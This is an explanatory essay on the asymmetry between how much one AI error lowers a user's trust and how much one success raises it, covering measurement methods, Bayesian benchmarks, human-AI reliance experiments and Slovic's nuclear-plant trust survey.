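# Why one AI error lowers trust more than one success raises it

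## What the asymmetry claim says and how it is measured

People who take advice from a machine often lose more trust in it after one wrong answer than they gain after one right answer. Suppose a user asks an AI system twenty questions, checks every reply, and after each one rates their trust in the system from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). The rating starts at 70 and rises one point after each of the first nineteen replies, which are all correct, to reach 89. The twentieth reply is wrong, and the rating drops to 81, which cancels the gains from eight correct replies.

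The one-point rise is a trust increment and the eight-point fall is a trust decrement. The asymmetry ratio is the average decrement divided by the average increment, which here is 8. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, an error moves trust more than a success does. Trust can still rise overall. This user ends up eleven points above the starting level of 70, because there were nineteen increments and only one decrement. The ratio would have to be 19 for the single error to bring the rating back to 70.

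Engineers were already studying this pattern in a simulated factory in the early 1990s. The practical worry is that people may trust automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See whose definitions many later studies borrow, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits. A sharp loss of trust after an error might save a ship, but it might also lead an operator to switch off a controller that is right nearly all the time.

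### Three claims

Discussions of the asymmetry often treat three different claims as one. The *basic asymmetry* is the claim that an error changes trust more than a success does. The *machine penalty* is the claim that this gap is larger for a machine adviser than for a human one. *Overreaction* is the claim that the gap is larger than the evidence justifies. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. The three users below are imaginary, and the numbers are changes in a 0–100 rating after one success and after one error.

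| User | Machine adviser | Human adviser | What the evidence justifies | Only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1, −8 | +1, −8 | +1, −8 | Basic asymmetry |
| Ben | +4, −4 | +4, −2 | +4, −4 | Machine penalty |
| Carla | +4, −4 | +4, −4 | +4, −2 | Overreaction |

Anna thought highly of both advisers from the start, so she learns more from a wrong answer than from a right one. She is correct to react more strongly to errors, and she treats the machine and the person alike. Ben's trust in the machine moves by four points in either direction, which is what the evidence supports. He treats the machine and the person differently because he forgives the person too much. Carla expected both advisers to be wrong about two times in three, so a right answer surprises her more and should change her trust more than a wrong one. Her trust changes by the same amount each time, so her asymmetry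 ratio is exactly 1, but she still gives errors too much weight.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known paper in the field, shows how easily the claims can be confused. It describes a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives twenty minutes late. It suggests that most people would shrug this off, but that many would hesitate to use a GPS device again if it had made the same mistake. This is a machine penalty, at least for errors. But the paper's subtitle also states that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms after seeing them err. That is a claim about overreaction, which needs separate evidence.

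### Trust and reliance

Here, trust means a user's stated belief that a system or adviser will perform well, usually given as a rating. Reliance is what the user does, such as following the advice, handing over a task or betting money on a forecaster. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine influence the attitude, and the attitude influences the intention to use the machine, which may or may not lead to use. The intention also depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the machine on and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. An operator who trusts the machine and intends to use it may still run out of time to engage it.

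People can also rely heavily on AI despite having little trust in it when no other help is available. In the student interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), one complaint about AI was "It's terrible at math", but there was also an admission that it was the only option for someone stuck at 2 AM.

An error can also affect trust and reliance differently because reliance may depend on how trust compares with the user's self-confidence. Suppose the user in the opening example stops consulting the AI system once trust in it falls below confidence in their own answers. The drop in trust from 89 to 81 would not change the user's behaviour if that confidence were 60, but it would end reliance if it were 85. A researcher who recorded only behaviour would see no reaction in the first case and a complete loss of reliance in the second, although trust fell by the same amount in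 both.

When people stop relying on a machine, their trust in it can stay low. People learn what a machine can do largely by using it, as Lee and See point out, so an operator who has switched it off sees no further successes. This matters most for machines that do a task themselves, such as an automatic pump controller, because nobody can observe the controller's performance while a person is running the pump. A system that only gives advice can regain trust even from someone who ignores its recommendations, if it keeps displaying them.

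Researchers have not always kept trust and reliance apart. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022; XAI means explainable AI) compares two experiments that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, which is reliance by the definitions above. Cheng and colleagues did measure trust, using a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions. The distinction matters because researchers cannot infer behaviour from ratings alone, or belief from behaviour alone. The review *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists several studies in which ratings and behaviour disagreed.

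Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's true reliability, so a user who thought a system infallible should trust it a little less after an error. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of how researchers measure competent use of AI, points out that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish two behaviours, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). One observed error could reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance at the same time, and a count of how often people follow the system would not separate the two changes.

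### Three measures

The most direct way to measure changes in trust is to ask for a rating after every trial. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had participants mark a line running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and converted each mark to a number between 0 and 100. The trust adjustment is each rating minus the previous one, so forty trials yield thirty-nine adjustments. Averaging the adjustments separately for right and wrong recommendations gives the increment and the decrement, respectively. Many older studies instead used a questionnaire at the end of the session. In the opening example, that questionnaire would give a score of 81, which would not show whether trust had climbed steadily by eleven points or had risen nineteen and fallen eight.

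Some of a high ratio of decrement to increment may come from the limits of the rating scale, since a user at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most five points but fall by 95. The ratio is also unstable when increments are tiny. For example, with a decrement of eight points, the ratio is 16 if the average increment is half a point and 8 if it is one point. A single question is also a limited measure of trust, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Longer scales are more reliable but tiresome to repeat forty times. A three-item scale by McGrath and colleagues, which *Beyond AI Literacy* describes, may be a workable compromise.

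Weight of advice is a measure of reliance for tasks with numerical answers. The participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110 has moved 10 of a possible 40, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they averaged the two numbers, and 1 means they adopted the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the first estimate is essential because a final answer close to the advice may come from someone whose first estimate was already close to it. For example, a final estimate of 138 gives a weight of 0.95 if the person began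 at 100, but only 0.33 if they began at 137.

Researchers differ in how they treat weights below 0 or above 1, and the choice can matter. If the participant in the example reacts against the advice and moves from 100 down to 90, the formula gives −0.25. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so this person would count as ignoring the advice. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, use absolute values in both the numerator and the denominator, so the same move gives +0.25, as if the person had moved towards the advice. That is a drawback in a study of errors, where some people may well move away from an adviser they have just seen fail. The formula can also produce large weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice is 102 and the first estimate 100, a shift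 of four units gives a weight of 2. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore leaves out cases in which the two differ by less than five units.

To measure the asymmetry using the weight participants give to advice, a researcher has to track that weight over several rounds. Participants make their final estimate before they learn whether the advice was good, so an error can't affect the weight until the next round at the earliest. Repeated measurement is still fairly uncommon. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that most score each interaction separately, with little attention to how reliance develops.

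Trust can also be measured by having people choose whose forecasts will determine their pay. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants predict how well business school students would do, and choose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would earn their bonus. One choice covered all ten predictions, each of which paid $1 if it fell within five percentiles of the student's true rank. The money makes careless answers less likely, but an all-or-nothing choice detects a change in trust only among people who were already close to switching. Because the choice is a comparison, a participant who picks their own forecasts may have lost trust in the model or gained confidence in themselves. Logg and colleagues add that people are attached to their own intuitions and sometimes follow them while admitting that another judgement is more likely to be correct, so they think weight of advice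 and this kind of choice measure somewhat different things.

### What a test of each claim needs

The opening example would make a poor experiment on the basic asymmetry. Its only error comes last, when trust is at its highest, so the effect of the error can't be separated from the effect of its position. A proper test needs several successes and several errors, in varied order, that the researcher can observe separately. It must also keep the rest of the trial constant, because users react to how the task turned out as well as to the machine. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, participants answered a memory question, saw a recommendation and answered again. The researchers could then compare trials in which both of the participant's answers were wrong, or both were right, and only the correctness of the recommendation differed.

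Even a clean difference of this kind does not establish its cause. It could reflect what psychologists call negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information more weight than equally strong good information, or one error may be stronger information than one success. With numerical forecasts, for example, a miss by forty units and a miss by two are unlikely to both match one exact hit in strength.

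Measuring the machine penalty requires a comparison with a human adviser who makes the same error. The neatest method is to keep the advice identical and change only its stated source. Logg and colleagues asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph and gave them all the advice "163 pounds", attributed either to an algorithm or to other participants. Leffrang and colleagues applied this method to errors by giving participants one badly wrong forecast of a river's water level, supposedly from an algorithm or from a human expert. The human adviser should also be someone other than the participant. People tend to overrate their own judgement, so comparing a machine with oneself mixes distrust of machines with self-confidence. The GPS story has this flaw because the person who errs in it is the driver.

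Researchers also have to do two things that are easy to omit. They have to record trust before the error, because a machine that starts with a higher rating has further to fall. They also have to show participants successes from both advisers. Without those successes, a study can compare the two drops in trust but not the two asymmetry ratios.

Overreaction is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires a benchmark for how much trust should have changed. The usual candidate is the Bayesian benchmark, the change in belief that probability theory prescribes given the outcome and the user's prior belief about the system's reliability. A difference in size between reactions to errors and to successes does not establish overreaction. *Learning to Trust* (2026) argues that people may respond more to whichever outcome is more informative about the AI in front of them, and that outcome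 varies by system. Trust ratings are also hard to compare with the benchmark. A mark of 81 on a trust scale does not mean that the user expects 81% of answers to be right, so a researcher cannot check it against a probability. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants for a figure that can be checked, the percentage of the model's estimates they thought would fall within five percentiles of the truth.

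Reliance can be judged by a simpler standard, the participant's expected bonus. Choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that performs better, which Dietvorst and colleagues call algorithm aversion, lowers that bonus regardless of how trust has changed, though the participant may not have been able to tell from a few forecasts that the algorithm was better. The right weight of advice is less clear. Averaging one's own estimate with the advice, a weight of 0.5, is generally the best policy when the adviser is one randomly chosen peer, but Logg and colleagues note that there is no clear rule for how much weight a single expert deserves. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 after an error could therefore be an overreaction or a correction, depending on how good the adviser is and how much the participant knew about that before the error.

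## How much one error should lower trust

How far trust should fall after an error depends mostly on how reliable the user expected the system to be. The Bayesian benchmark uses that expectation to calculate exactly how far trust should fall after an error and rise after a success.

### The benchmark for a single outcome

Suppose a user believes that a system has a fixed chance of being right each time, but isn't sure what that chance is. Statisticians usually describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over every possible reliability from 0 to 1. Here a is the number of successes and b is the number of errors. Some of these may be imaginary, representing expectations the user already had from advertising or similar products. The mean, m = a/(a + b), is the reliability the user expects and the probability they should give to the next answer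 being right. The total, n = a + b, is the amount of evidence behind the belief.

A success adds one to a, and an error adds one to b. The mean therefore moves from a/n to (a + 1)/(n + 1) after a success, or to a/(n + 1) after an error:

rise after a success = (a + 1)/(n + 1) − a/n = (1 − m)/(n + 1)

fall after an error = a/n − a/(n + 1) = m/(n + 1)

Dividing the fall by the rise cancels the n + 1 and leaves m/(1 − m), the user's estimated odds of success. A user with the belief Beta(9, 1) expects a reliability of 0.9. One success raises this to 10/11, or 0.909, and one error lowers it to 9/11, or 0.818.

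| Belief | Expected reliability | Rise after a success | Fall after an error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 9 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 |
| Beta(99, 1) | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 99 |

As a user gathers more evidence, a success or an error should change trust less, but the ratio between the two changes stays the same. The changes are equal when the user expects the system to be right half the time. If the user expects it to be right less often than that, a success should change trust more than an error. Carla expected her advisers to be right one time in three, so her trust should have risen four points after a success and fallen two after an error.

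*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found a similar pattern among people working with a table-clearing robot. The higher their trust was, the more they seemed to lose after a failure and the less they gained after a success. Bayesian updating would produce this pattern, but so might a rating scale with a top and a bottom.

The formula compares a rise and a fall from the same belief, and the ratio can be quite different when the rises are averaged over a whole session. The user in the opening example climbed from 70 to 89 over nineteen correct answers and then lost eight points after an error. If those ratings were percentages, the only Beta belief that makes the same climb starts with n = 11. It rises 2.5 points after the first success and 0.4 after the last, then falls 2.9 points after the error. The average rise is one point, so the benchmark ratio for that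 session is 2.9. The user's fall was therefore nearly three times too large, even though the user's ratio of 8 matches the odds of success at 89%, which are about 8 to 1.

### Why the expected change is zero

The ratio does not depend on the Beta distribution. It follows from a more general rule, that a rational person's expected change in belief is zero. Someone who thought the next answer would, on average, leave them more trusting would already have a reason to trust the system more, and should do so now. In symbols, the reliability a user expects today is an average of what they would expect after each outcome:

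expected reliability now = P(success) × expected reliability after a success + P(error) × expected reliability after an error

Rearranging this gives P(success) × rise = P(error) × fall. If errors are rare, each one must lower belief much more than each success raises it for the two sides to balance. With Beta(9, 1), the two sides are 0.9 × 0.0091 and 0.1 × 0.082, both about 0.008.

Mathematicians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to a patient's estimated risk, which should not systematically keep drifting in the same direction after it has been updated on a test result. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the idea as a test of rationality. If a person's starting belief predicts which way the belief will move, the person is not updating rationally.

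So a sensible user's trust in a reliable system builds slowly and drops quickly. The psychologist Paul Slovic made a similar point about nuclear power when he remarked that rare accidents are informative. But the rule fixes only the ratio between the rise after a success and the drop after an error, and that ratio depends on the user's own expectations. If a system is better than its user thinks, trust should rise on average as the evidence comes in.

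An AI's stated confidence can change whether errors or successes affect trust more. In *Learning to Trust*, the AI was right half the time and stated how confident it was. When it overstated its confidence, the fitted learning rate for participants' baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after successes. When it understated its confidence, the rates were 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes. A general bias against errors would have made the rate higher after errors in both cases.

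### Bad systems and broken ones

A Beta belief treats every level of reliability as possible, but sometimes a user has only two in mind. Suppose a product comes in two versions, one 99% reliable and the other 70%, and the user doesn't know which they have. A success is 0.99/0.70 = 1.41 times as likely from the good version, so it multiplies the odds of having the good version by 1.41. An error is 30 times as likely from the bad version, so it divides those odds by 30. Ten successes multiply the odds by about 32, so one error cancels about ten successes. In log odds, each success adds 0.35 and each error subtracts 3.40.

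That figure of ten is the same whatever the user believed beforehand, but the changes in expected reliability have a different ratio. If the two versions are equally likely at first, the user expects a reliability of 0.845. A success raises it to 0.870 and an error lowers it to 0.709, so the error changes it about 5.5 times as much. This ratio again equals the odds of success, 0.845/0.155. A claim that one error "cancels" some number of successes therefore needs to specify the scale.

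Long experience should normally make a single error less important. With a belief of Beta(990, 10), one error lowers expected reliability by only 0.001. But that assumes the system can't change. Suppose instead that the system is 99% reliable when healthy and 50% reliable when broken, and that there is a 1% chance it has broken. Expected reliability is then 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.985. After one error, the probability that the system is broken becomes

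(0.01 × 0.50) ÷ (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34

and expected reliability falls to about 0.83. A success would have raised it by about 0.002. The ratio is 66, which is once more the odds of success. The fall is as large as it would be for a newcomer whose Beta belief had the same mean but only about five observations behind it. The next answer then matters a great deal: a second error would lower expected reliability to 0.52, while a success would raise it to 0.89.

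This reasoning is close to what researchers call the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines either work without error or are broken. For someone who fully holds this view, one error proves that the machine is broken. If they started with a 1% chance of a fault and assumed the same 50% reliability when broken, their expected reliability would fall from 0.995 to 0.50. The inference is valid, but the premise is wrong for AI systems that make occasional errors while working normally. The Bayesian benchmark takes the prior as given, so by that standard this user would not be overreacting, despite starting from a bad assumption. Better information about normal error rates would help them more than advice to stay calm after an error.

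### How a small change in belief can end reliance

A small change in a user's belief about a system's accuracy can reverse the decision to rely on it. Suppose a correct answer saves the user one minute and a wrong answer loses nineteen. If m is the user's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, relying on the system saves time on average when m × 1 is greater than (1 − m) × 19, so m must be above 0.95. In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one.

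A user with the belief Beta(48, 2) expects a reliability of 0.96 and gains 0.20 minutes per use on average, so they should rely on the system. One error lowers expected reliability to 48/51, or about 0.94, and turns the average gain into a loss of 0.18 minutes. The user should now stop relying on the system, even though expected reliability has fallen by less than two percentage points. If a wrong answer wasted only one minute, the threshold for relying on the system would be 0.50, and the same error would not change the user's decision.

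This user would need to see nine successes in a row to reach the threshold again, or twenty-four to return to their original belief. They may see none if they have switched the system off. A user who expects to need the system often can therefore benefit from continuing to use it a little below the threshold to learn more about it. But abandoning a system after one error is not in itself evidence of an overreaction. To judge that, a researcher would need to know how much harm an error does and how close the user was to the threshold.

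### Signs of miscalibration

An asymmetry ratio above the user's own odds of success is one sign that they give errors too much weight. If a user gives the next answer a 90% chance of being right, the odds are 9 to 1, so a ratio of twenty would be too high. The comparison requires a stated probability rather than a trust rating, and the answers must be fairly precise. A user with the belief Beta(9, 1) who only reports changes of at least five points would report a fall of eight points after an error but nothing after a success. They would need ten successes in a row before reporting a rise. Over a few trials their ratio would look infinite, even though their belief had changed by the right amount.

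A different test measures how much beliefs move in total. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that a Bayesian's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as their uncertainty falls. A user whose trust swings back and forth for a long time without becoming more certain is reacting too strongly to something, though the test doesn't show whether it is the errors. The pattern named in the paper's title would push the asymmetry ratio below the benchmark. With a reliable system, a success is a weak signal and an error a strong one, so people would infer too much from successes and too little from errors.

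Miscalibration can also show in where trust settles. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, altered the Beta tally so that each success adds a weight ws to a, and each failure adds a weight wf to b. If the system's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

(r × ws) ÷ (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

With equal weights, this equals r. With the weights of 20 for success and 50 for failure in Guo and Yang's illustration, a user would come to trust a 90% reliable system as if it were 78% reliable. Smaller differences in weight matter much less. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) found weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure in a related model of trust in a robot that moved tiles. If those weights applied to whole tasks, trust in a 90% reliable system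 would settle at 88%.

Guo and Yang fitted their model to trust ratings from 39 people who worked with simulated drones, and report that most gave failures more weight than successes. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model treats a trust rating as a probability.

The same problem affects the final ratings in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment. After forty trials, average trust was 56.6 with a 70% reliable aid, 73.8 with an 80% reliable aid and 81.6 with a 90% reliable aid. All three ratings are below the aid's actual reliability, but participants may not have meant them as percentages, and forty trials may not have been enough for trust to settle. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites other studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, and suggests that a perfect automation schema may be the reason. Slow learning from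 a low starting point could also produce an underestimate.

The most practical sign that a user has overreacted to an error is a choice that loses money. Suppose the user with the belief Beta(48, 2) gains $1 from each correct answer and loses $9 from each wrong one, so the system is worth using only if its reliability is above 0.90. After one error, expected reliability is still 0.94, and giving up the system would cost the user about 41 cents per use on average. A researcher should judge this choice by the evidence the user had at the time, since the system may later turn out better or worse than that evidence suggested.

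### The bookkeeping trap

Once trust has levelled off, the asymmetry ratio is set by the system's accuracy and is no longer evidence about psychology. If trust ends a run of trials where it began, the total rise must equal the total fall. A system that is right 90% of the time produces nine successes for every error, so the average fall must be nine times the average rise.

If a session has thirty-six successes and four errors, and each error lowers trust by five points, the errors remove twenty points in total. If trust ends where it started, the successes must have added twenty points, or 0.56 each, so one error changes trust 9 times as much as one success. If trust ends ten points higher, the successes must have added thirty points, or 0.83 each, and the ratio is 6. These ratios follow from the arithmetic, whether the user was a careful Bayesian or moved the slider arbitrarily.

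Comparing the ratio of a user's average fall in trust to their average rise with the system's record can hide a real bias. The earlier user, who gives failures 2.5 times the weight of successes, settles at 78% trust in a 90% reliable system. Their average fall is nine times their average rise, which matches the system's nine successes per error. But at 78% trust, their own odds of success are only 3.6 to 1, so the ratio should be 3.6. A researcher can detect the overweighting only by comparing the ratio with the user's stated belief.

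This arithmetic can also create a false difference between groups. For systems that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the ratios of the drop in trust after an error to the rise after a success would be 2.3, 4 and 9 once trust has levelled off. A researcher might conclude that people become more sensitive to errors as systems improve, even though the arithmetic alone produces these ratios. Yang and colleagues used these three reliabilities, so comparisons of the trust changes they measured need to account for this effect.

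Researchers can avoid this problem by studying the first few trials, before trust has settled, and by randomising whether a participant sees a success or an error at a given point. They can also ask participants in advance what they would believe after each outcome, so that the rise and the fall are measured from the same starting point.

Comparisons of what people do after errors can also mislead because some people account for more of the errors than others. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that participants revised their beliefs in 10.7% of cases on the task after an apparently obvious AI mistake, compared with 22.0% of other cases. But these mistakes were concentrated among participants who rarely revised their beliefs anyway. After adjusting for the participant, the round and the recommendation, the difference was 0.7 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

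### How people compare with the benchmark

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's updating directly with the Bayesian benchmark. Each of the 240 participants did ten trials of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures. A scripted AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also reported the probability that the AI would be right next time.

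The benchmark also requires n, the amount of evidence behind each person's prior. To estimate it, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 80% and expects to move to 82% or 72%, respectively, has an n of 9. The researchers then calculated the Bayesian change for every trial and compared it with the change participants reported.

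People's beliefs changed in the right direction, but only about half as much as the benchmark implied (slope 0.52, standard error 0.06). This counts against the idea that people generally overreact to what an AI does. It doesn't settle whether they give errors too much weight relative to successes, because the analysis combined the two. A user who halved every rise and every fall would still match the benchmark's asymmetry ratio. The slope also depends on participants' forecasts of their own reactions. If people exaggerate how they would respond to a hypothetical error, the benchmark changes will be too large and their real responses will look too small by comparison.

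In Biswas and colleagues' main model of delegation, participants' odds of letting the AI answer were about 17% lower when these beliefs were ten points lower. A single user with a fixed threshold would switch all at once, but a group of users with different thresholds could easily produce this gradual change.

The average slope includes many reported beliefs that did not change at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs stayed exactly the same after feedback. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to the Bayesian value of 1. This does not make those participants good Bayesians, because the calculation excludes every report they left unchanged. Unchanged reports might reflect stubbornness, rounding or a reluctance to bother with small changes.

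In the reanalysis, people were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they expected, as the benchmark would suggest. At the same distance from expectation, the odds of a change were about 12% lower after a success than after an error. Biswas and colleagues note that this could come from extra sensitivity to failures, but also from beliefs near the top of the scale or from coarse reporting. When they fitted competing models to 656 sequences of beliefs, a model with no change fit best for 35.5%, one with different learning rates for good and bad news for 26.1%, and standard Bayesian updating for 0.9%. Ten trials are too few to put much faith in these classifications. In simulations, the procedure correctly identified the model with different learning rates only 40% of the time.

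The standard Bayesian model also fits people's judgements over longer sequences poorly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students identified ships with the help of an automated aid and judged its reliability after every decision. Among students for whom one model clearly fitted best, it was the Bayesian model for 0% to 9%, depending on the condition. The students gave recent outcomes more weight than the Bayesian model does, because it counts all evidence equally. This was sensible in most conditions, where the aid's reliability changed without warning. But even when reliability stayed constant, the Bayesian model was best for only 4%.

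The simplest alternative to the benchmark is the delta rule, in which a person moves their current belief m a fixed fraction α of the way toward each outcome, counting a success as 1 and an error as 0. A success raises belief by α(1 − m) and an error lowers it by αm, so the ratio of the drop to the rise is m/(1 − m), the same as the benchmark's. A person can therefore have the right ratio while learning quite differently, because the delta rule never becomes less responsive as evidence builds up, whereas the benchmark does.

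The model that did best overall combines a slow and a fast delta rule. In this model, people report the slow estimate unless the fast one differs from it by more than a threshold. For one of Strickland and colleagues' groups, the slow rate averaged 3%, the fast rate 35% and the threshold 30 points. If both estimates start at 95%, an error lowers the slow one to 92% and the fast one to 62%. The gap is just over 30 points, so the reported belief drops to 62%. One success then narrows the gap to 17 points, and the reported belief returns to 92%. An experiment that ended with the error would show a large drop in trust but not the recovery one trial later.

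People can also misjudge an adviser by using the wrong evidence, which the asymmetry ratio may not reveal. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) had 25 participants bet on whether people and algorithms would correctly predict the movement of a financial asset. Each correct bet won $1 and each wrong bet lost $1. Every adviser had a fixed chance of being right, so only their record mattered, but participants also gave advisers credit for predictions that the participants agreed with. Averaged over all trials, past successes and errors affected bets on people about as much as bets on algorithms. But when participants had agreed with the prediction, they gave people more credit than algorithms for being right and penalised people less for being wrong.

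## A nuclear plant survey and the trust asymmetry principle

Psychologists who study public reactions to hazards call their version of the basic asymmetry the trust asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. The best-known evidence for it comes from a survey about an imaginary nuclear power plant, which Paul Slovic and three colleagues ran in April 1992 and which Slovic (1993) described in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. Participants judged the plant's managers rather than a machine, so the survey can't test the machine penalty. But researchers who disagreed about the cause of the asymmetry proposed several explanations of why an error might count for more than a success, and most could apply to machines too.

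### Forty-five pieces of news

The 103 participants were mostly students at the University of Oregon. The questionnaire, which Slovic (1998) archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, asked them to imagine a plant in their own community and listed 45 pieces of news about it, 26 good and 19 bad. They decided whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and rated the size of the change from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful). They treated each item as if it were the only news they had heard.

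That instruction gives every rise and fall in trust the same starting point. Participants also rated the change in trust, so someone who already trusted the managers a great deal could still report a large increase.

One matched pair of items concerned the health of people living near the plant. When their health was reported as worse than average, 50.0% of participants rated the effect on their trust at 6 or 7, compared with 18.3% when it was reported as better than average. The two reports are not equally good evidence about the managers. Poor health nearby might mean that the plant is leaking radiation, but a well-run plant has no obvious way of making its neighbours healthier than other people.

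Slovic's original paper gave only the shares of participants who chose the most extreme ratings, which could differ for good and bad news even if the average changes in trust were the same size. White and Eiser (2005) therefore re-examined the data in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) gives the averages. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news changed trust by −4.73 and good news by +3.07. The asymmetry ratio is 1.54, which is a clear difference but far smaller than the idea that a single mistake destroys trust would suggest.

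The average also depends on which items the researchers wrote. The good news that raised trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant, and the good news that raised it least was that the plant gave money to local charities. The bad news that lowered trust most was that someone had falsified records or that employees had been drunk on the job. A serious accident that the managers brought under control was among the bad items that lowered it least. Much of the damage in the survey came from dishonesty and negligence, which are rather different from an honest mistake.

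A ratio of 1.54 also doesn't show that participants overreacted. If a person knows that one of two opposite reports is coming and thinks the good one is about 61% likely, the Bayesian benchmark gives that same ratio. Someone who was more confident of a good report about, say, the plant's record keeping should have had a higher ratio. The impact ratings can't show whether participants overreacted, because they aren't probabilities.

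### Slovic's reasons for the asymmetry

Slovic gave four reasons why trust should be easier to lose than to gain:

- Bad events are easier to notice. An accident or a lie is a definite incident, while good performance often consists of nothing going wrong. Slovic asked how many positive events a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant represents.
- Bad events carry more weight once people have noticed them.
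- People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news.
- Distrust sustains itself. It keeps people away from experiences that might correct it, and it affects how they interpret whatever they hear next.

The survey mainly tests whether bad events carry more weight than good ones. Participants read every item, good or bad, so differences in visibility could hardly affect the results. The questionnaire also presented the news as fact, which left less room for doubts about the source. Evidence on credibility comes from a separate study by Siegrist and Cvetkovich, which Eiser and White summarise. People who read that a food colouring was harmful trusted the message more, on average, than people who read that it was safe.

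Slovic argued that a rare accident at a nuclear plant reveals more about its risk than a day without one, or even many such days. Participants seemed to take the length of a safe record into account, since five years without problems raised their trust more than one year did. Slovic's account includes both a psychological tendency to dwell on the negative and a sound reason to learn more from accidents, and the survey does not separate them.

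### How many acts establish a trait

The claim that bad acts weigh more drew on research into how people judge each other's characters. In 1986 the psychologists Rothbart and Park asked people how many instances of behaviour it would take to establish or refute that someone had each of 150 personality traits, ranging from very favourable to very unfavourable. Favourable traits were "hard to acquire but easy to lose", and unfavourable ones were the reverse. Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White (2022) note in *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self* that only ten or eleven people made each type of judgement.

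One explanation is that good behaviour is more common. Moore, Behrends and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of the Baserate Frequency of Correspondent Behavior and Trait Stereotypes*, asked people to estimate how often various behaviours occur. People appear to demand more evidence for a trait when they expect the matching behaviour from everybody. Most people, including most liars, tell the truth most of the time, so a true statement does little to establish honesty, while a lie counts for more because it is unusual. On this account, a reputation for honesty would be easy to lose even if people had no special sensitivity to bad news.

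Other psychologists think bad information has an extra effect of its own. The most influential statement of this view, the review *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), covers memory, emotion, close relationships, learning and other areas. It concludes that bad events have more impact than good events of the same type, though many good events can together outweigh a bad one. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that this difference evolved because ignoring a danger even once can kill an animal, while missing an opportunity may only lead to regret.

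The review is better evidence of how widespread the effect is than of how large it is. The reviewers started from about 100 replies to a request they had sent to a mailing list of psychologists, not from a systematic literature search, and they cared more about covering many areas than about the strength of the evidence in each. In one of their examples, a 1961 study of job interviews by Bolster and Springbett, interviewers who favoured a candidate needed 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information to change their minds, while those who opposed one needed 8.8 favourable pieces. But as Baumeister and colleagues point out, hiring a bad employee may cost more than turning away a good one. An interviewer could therefore weigh both kinds of information correctly and still require more evidence to hire than to reject.

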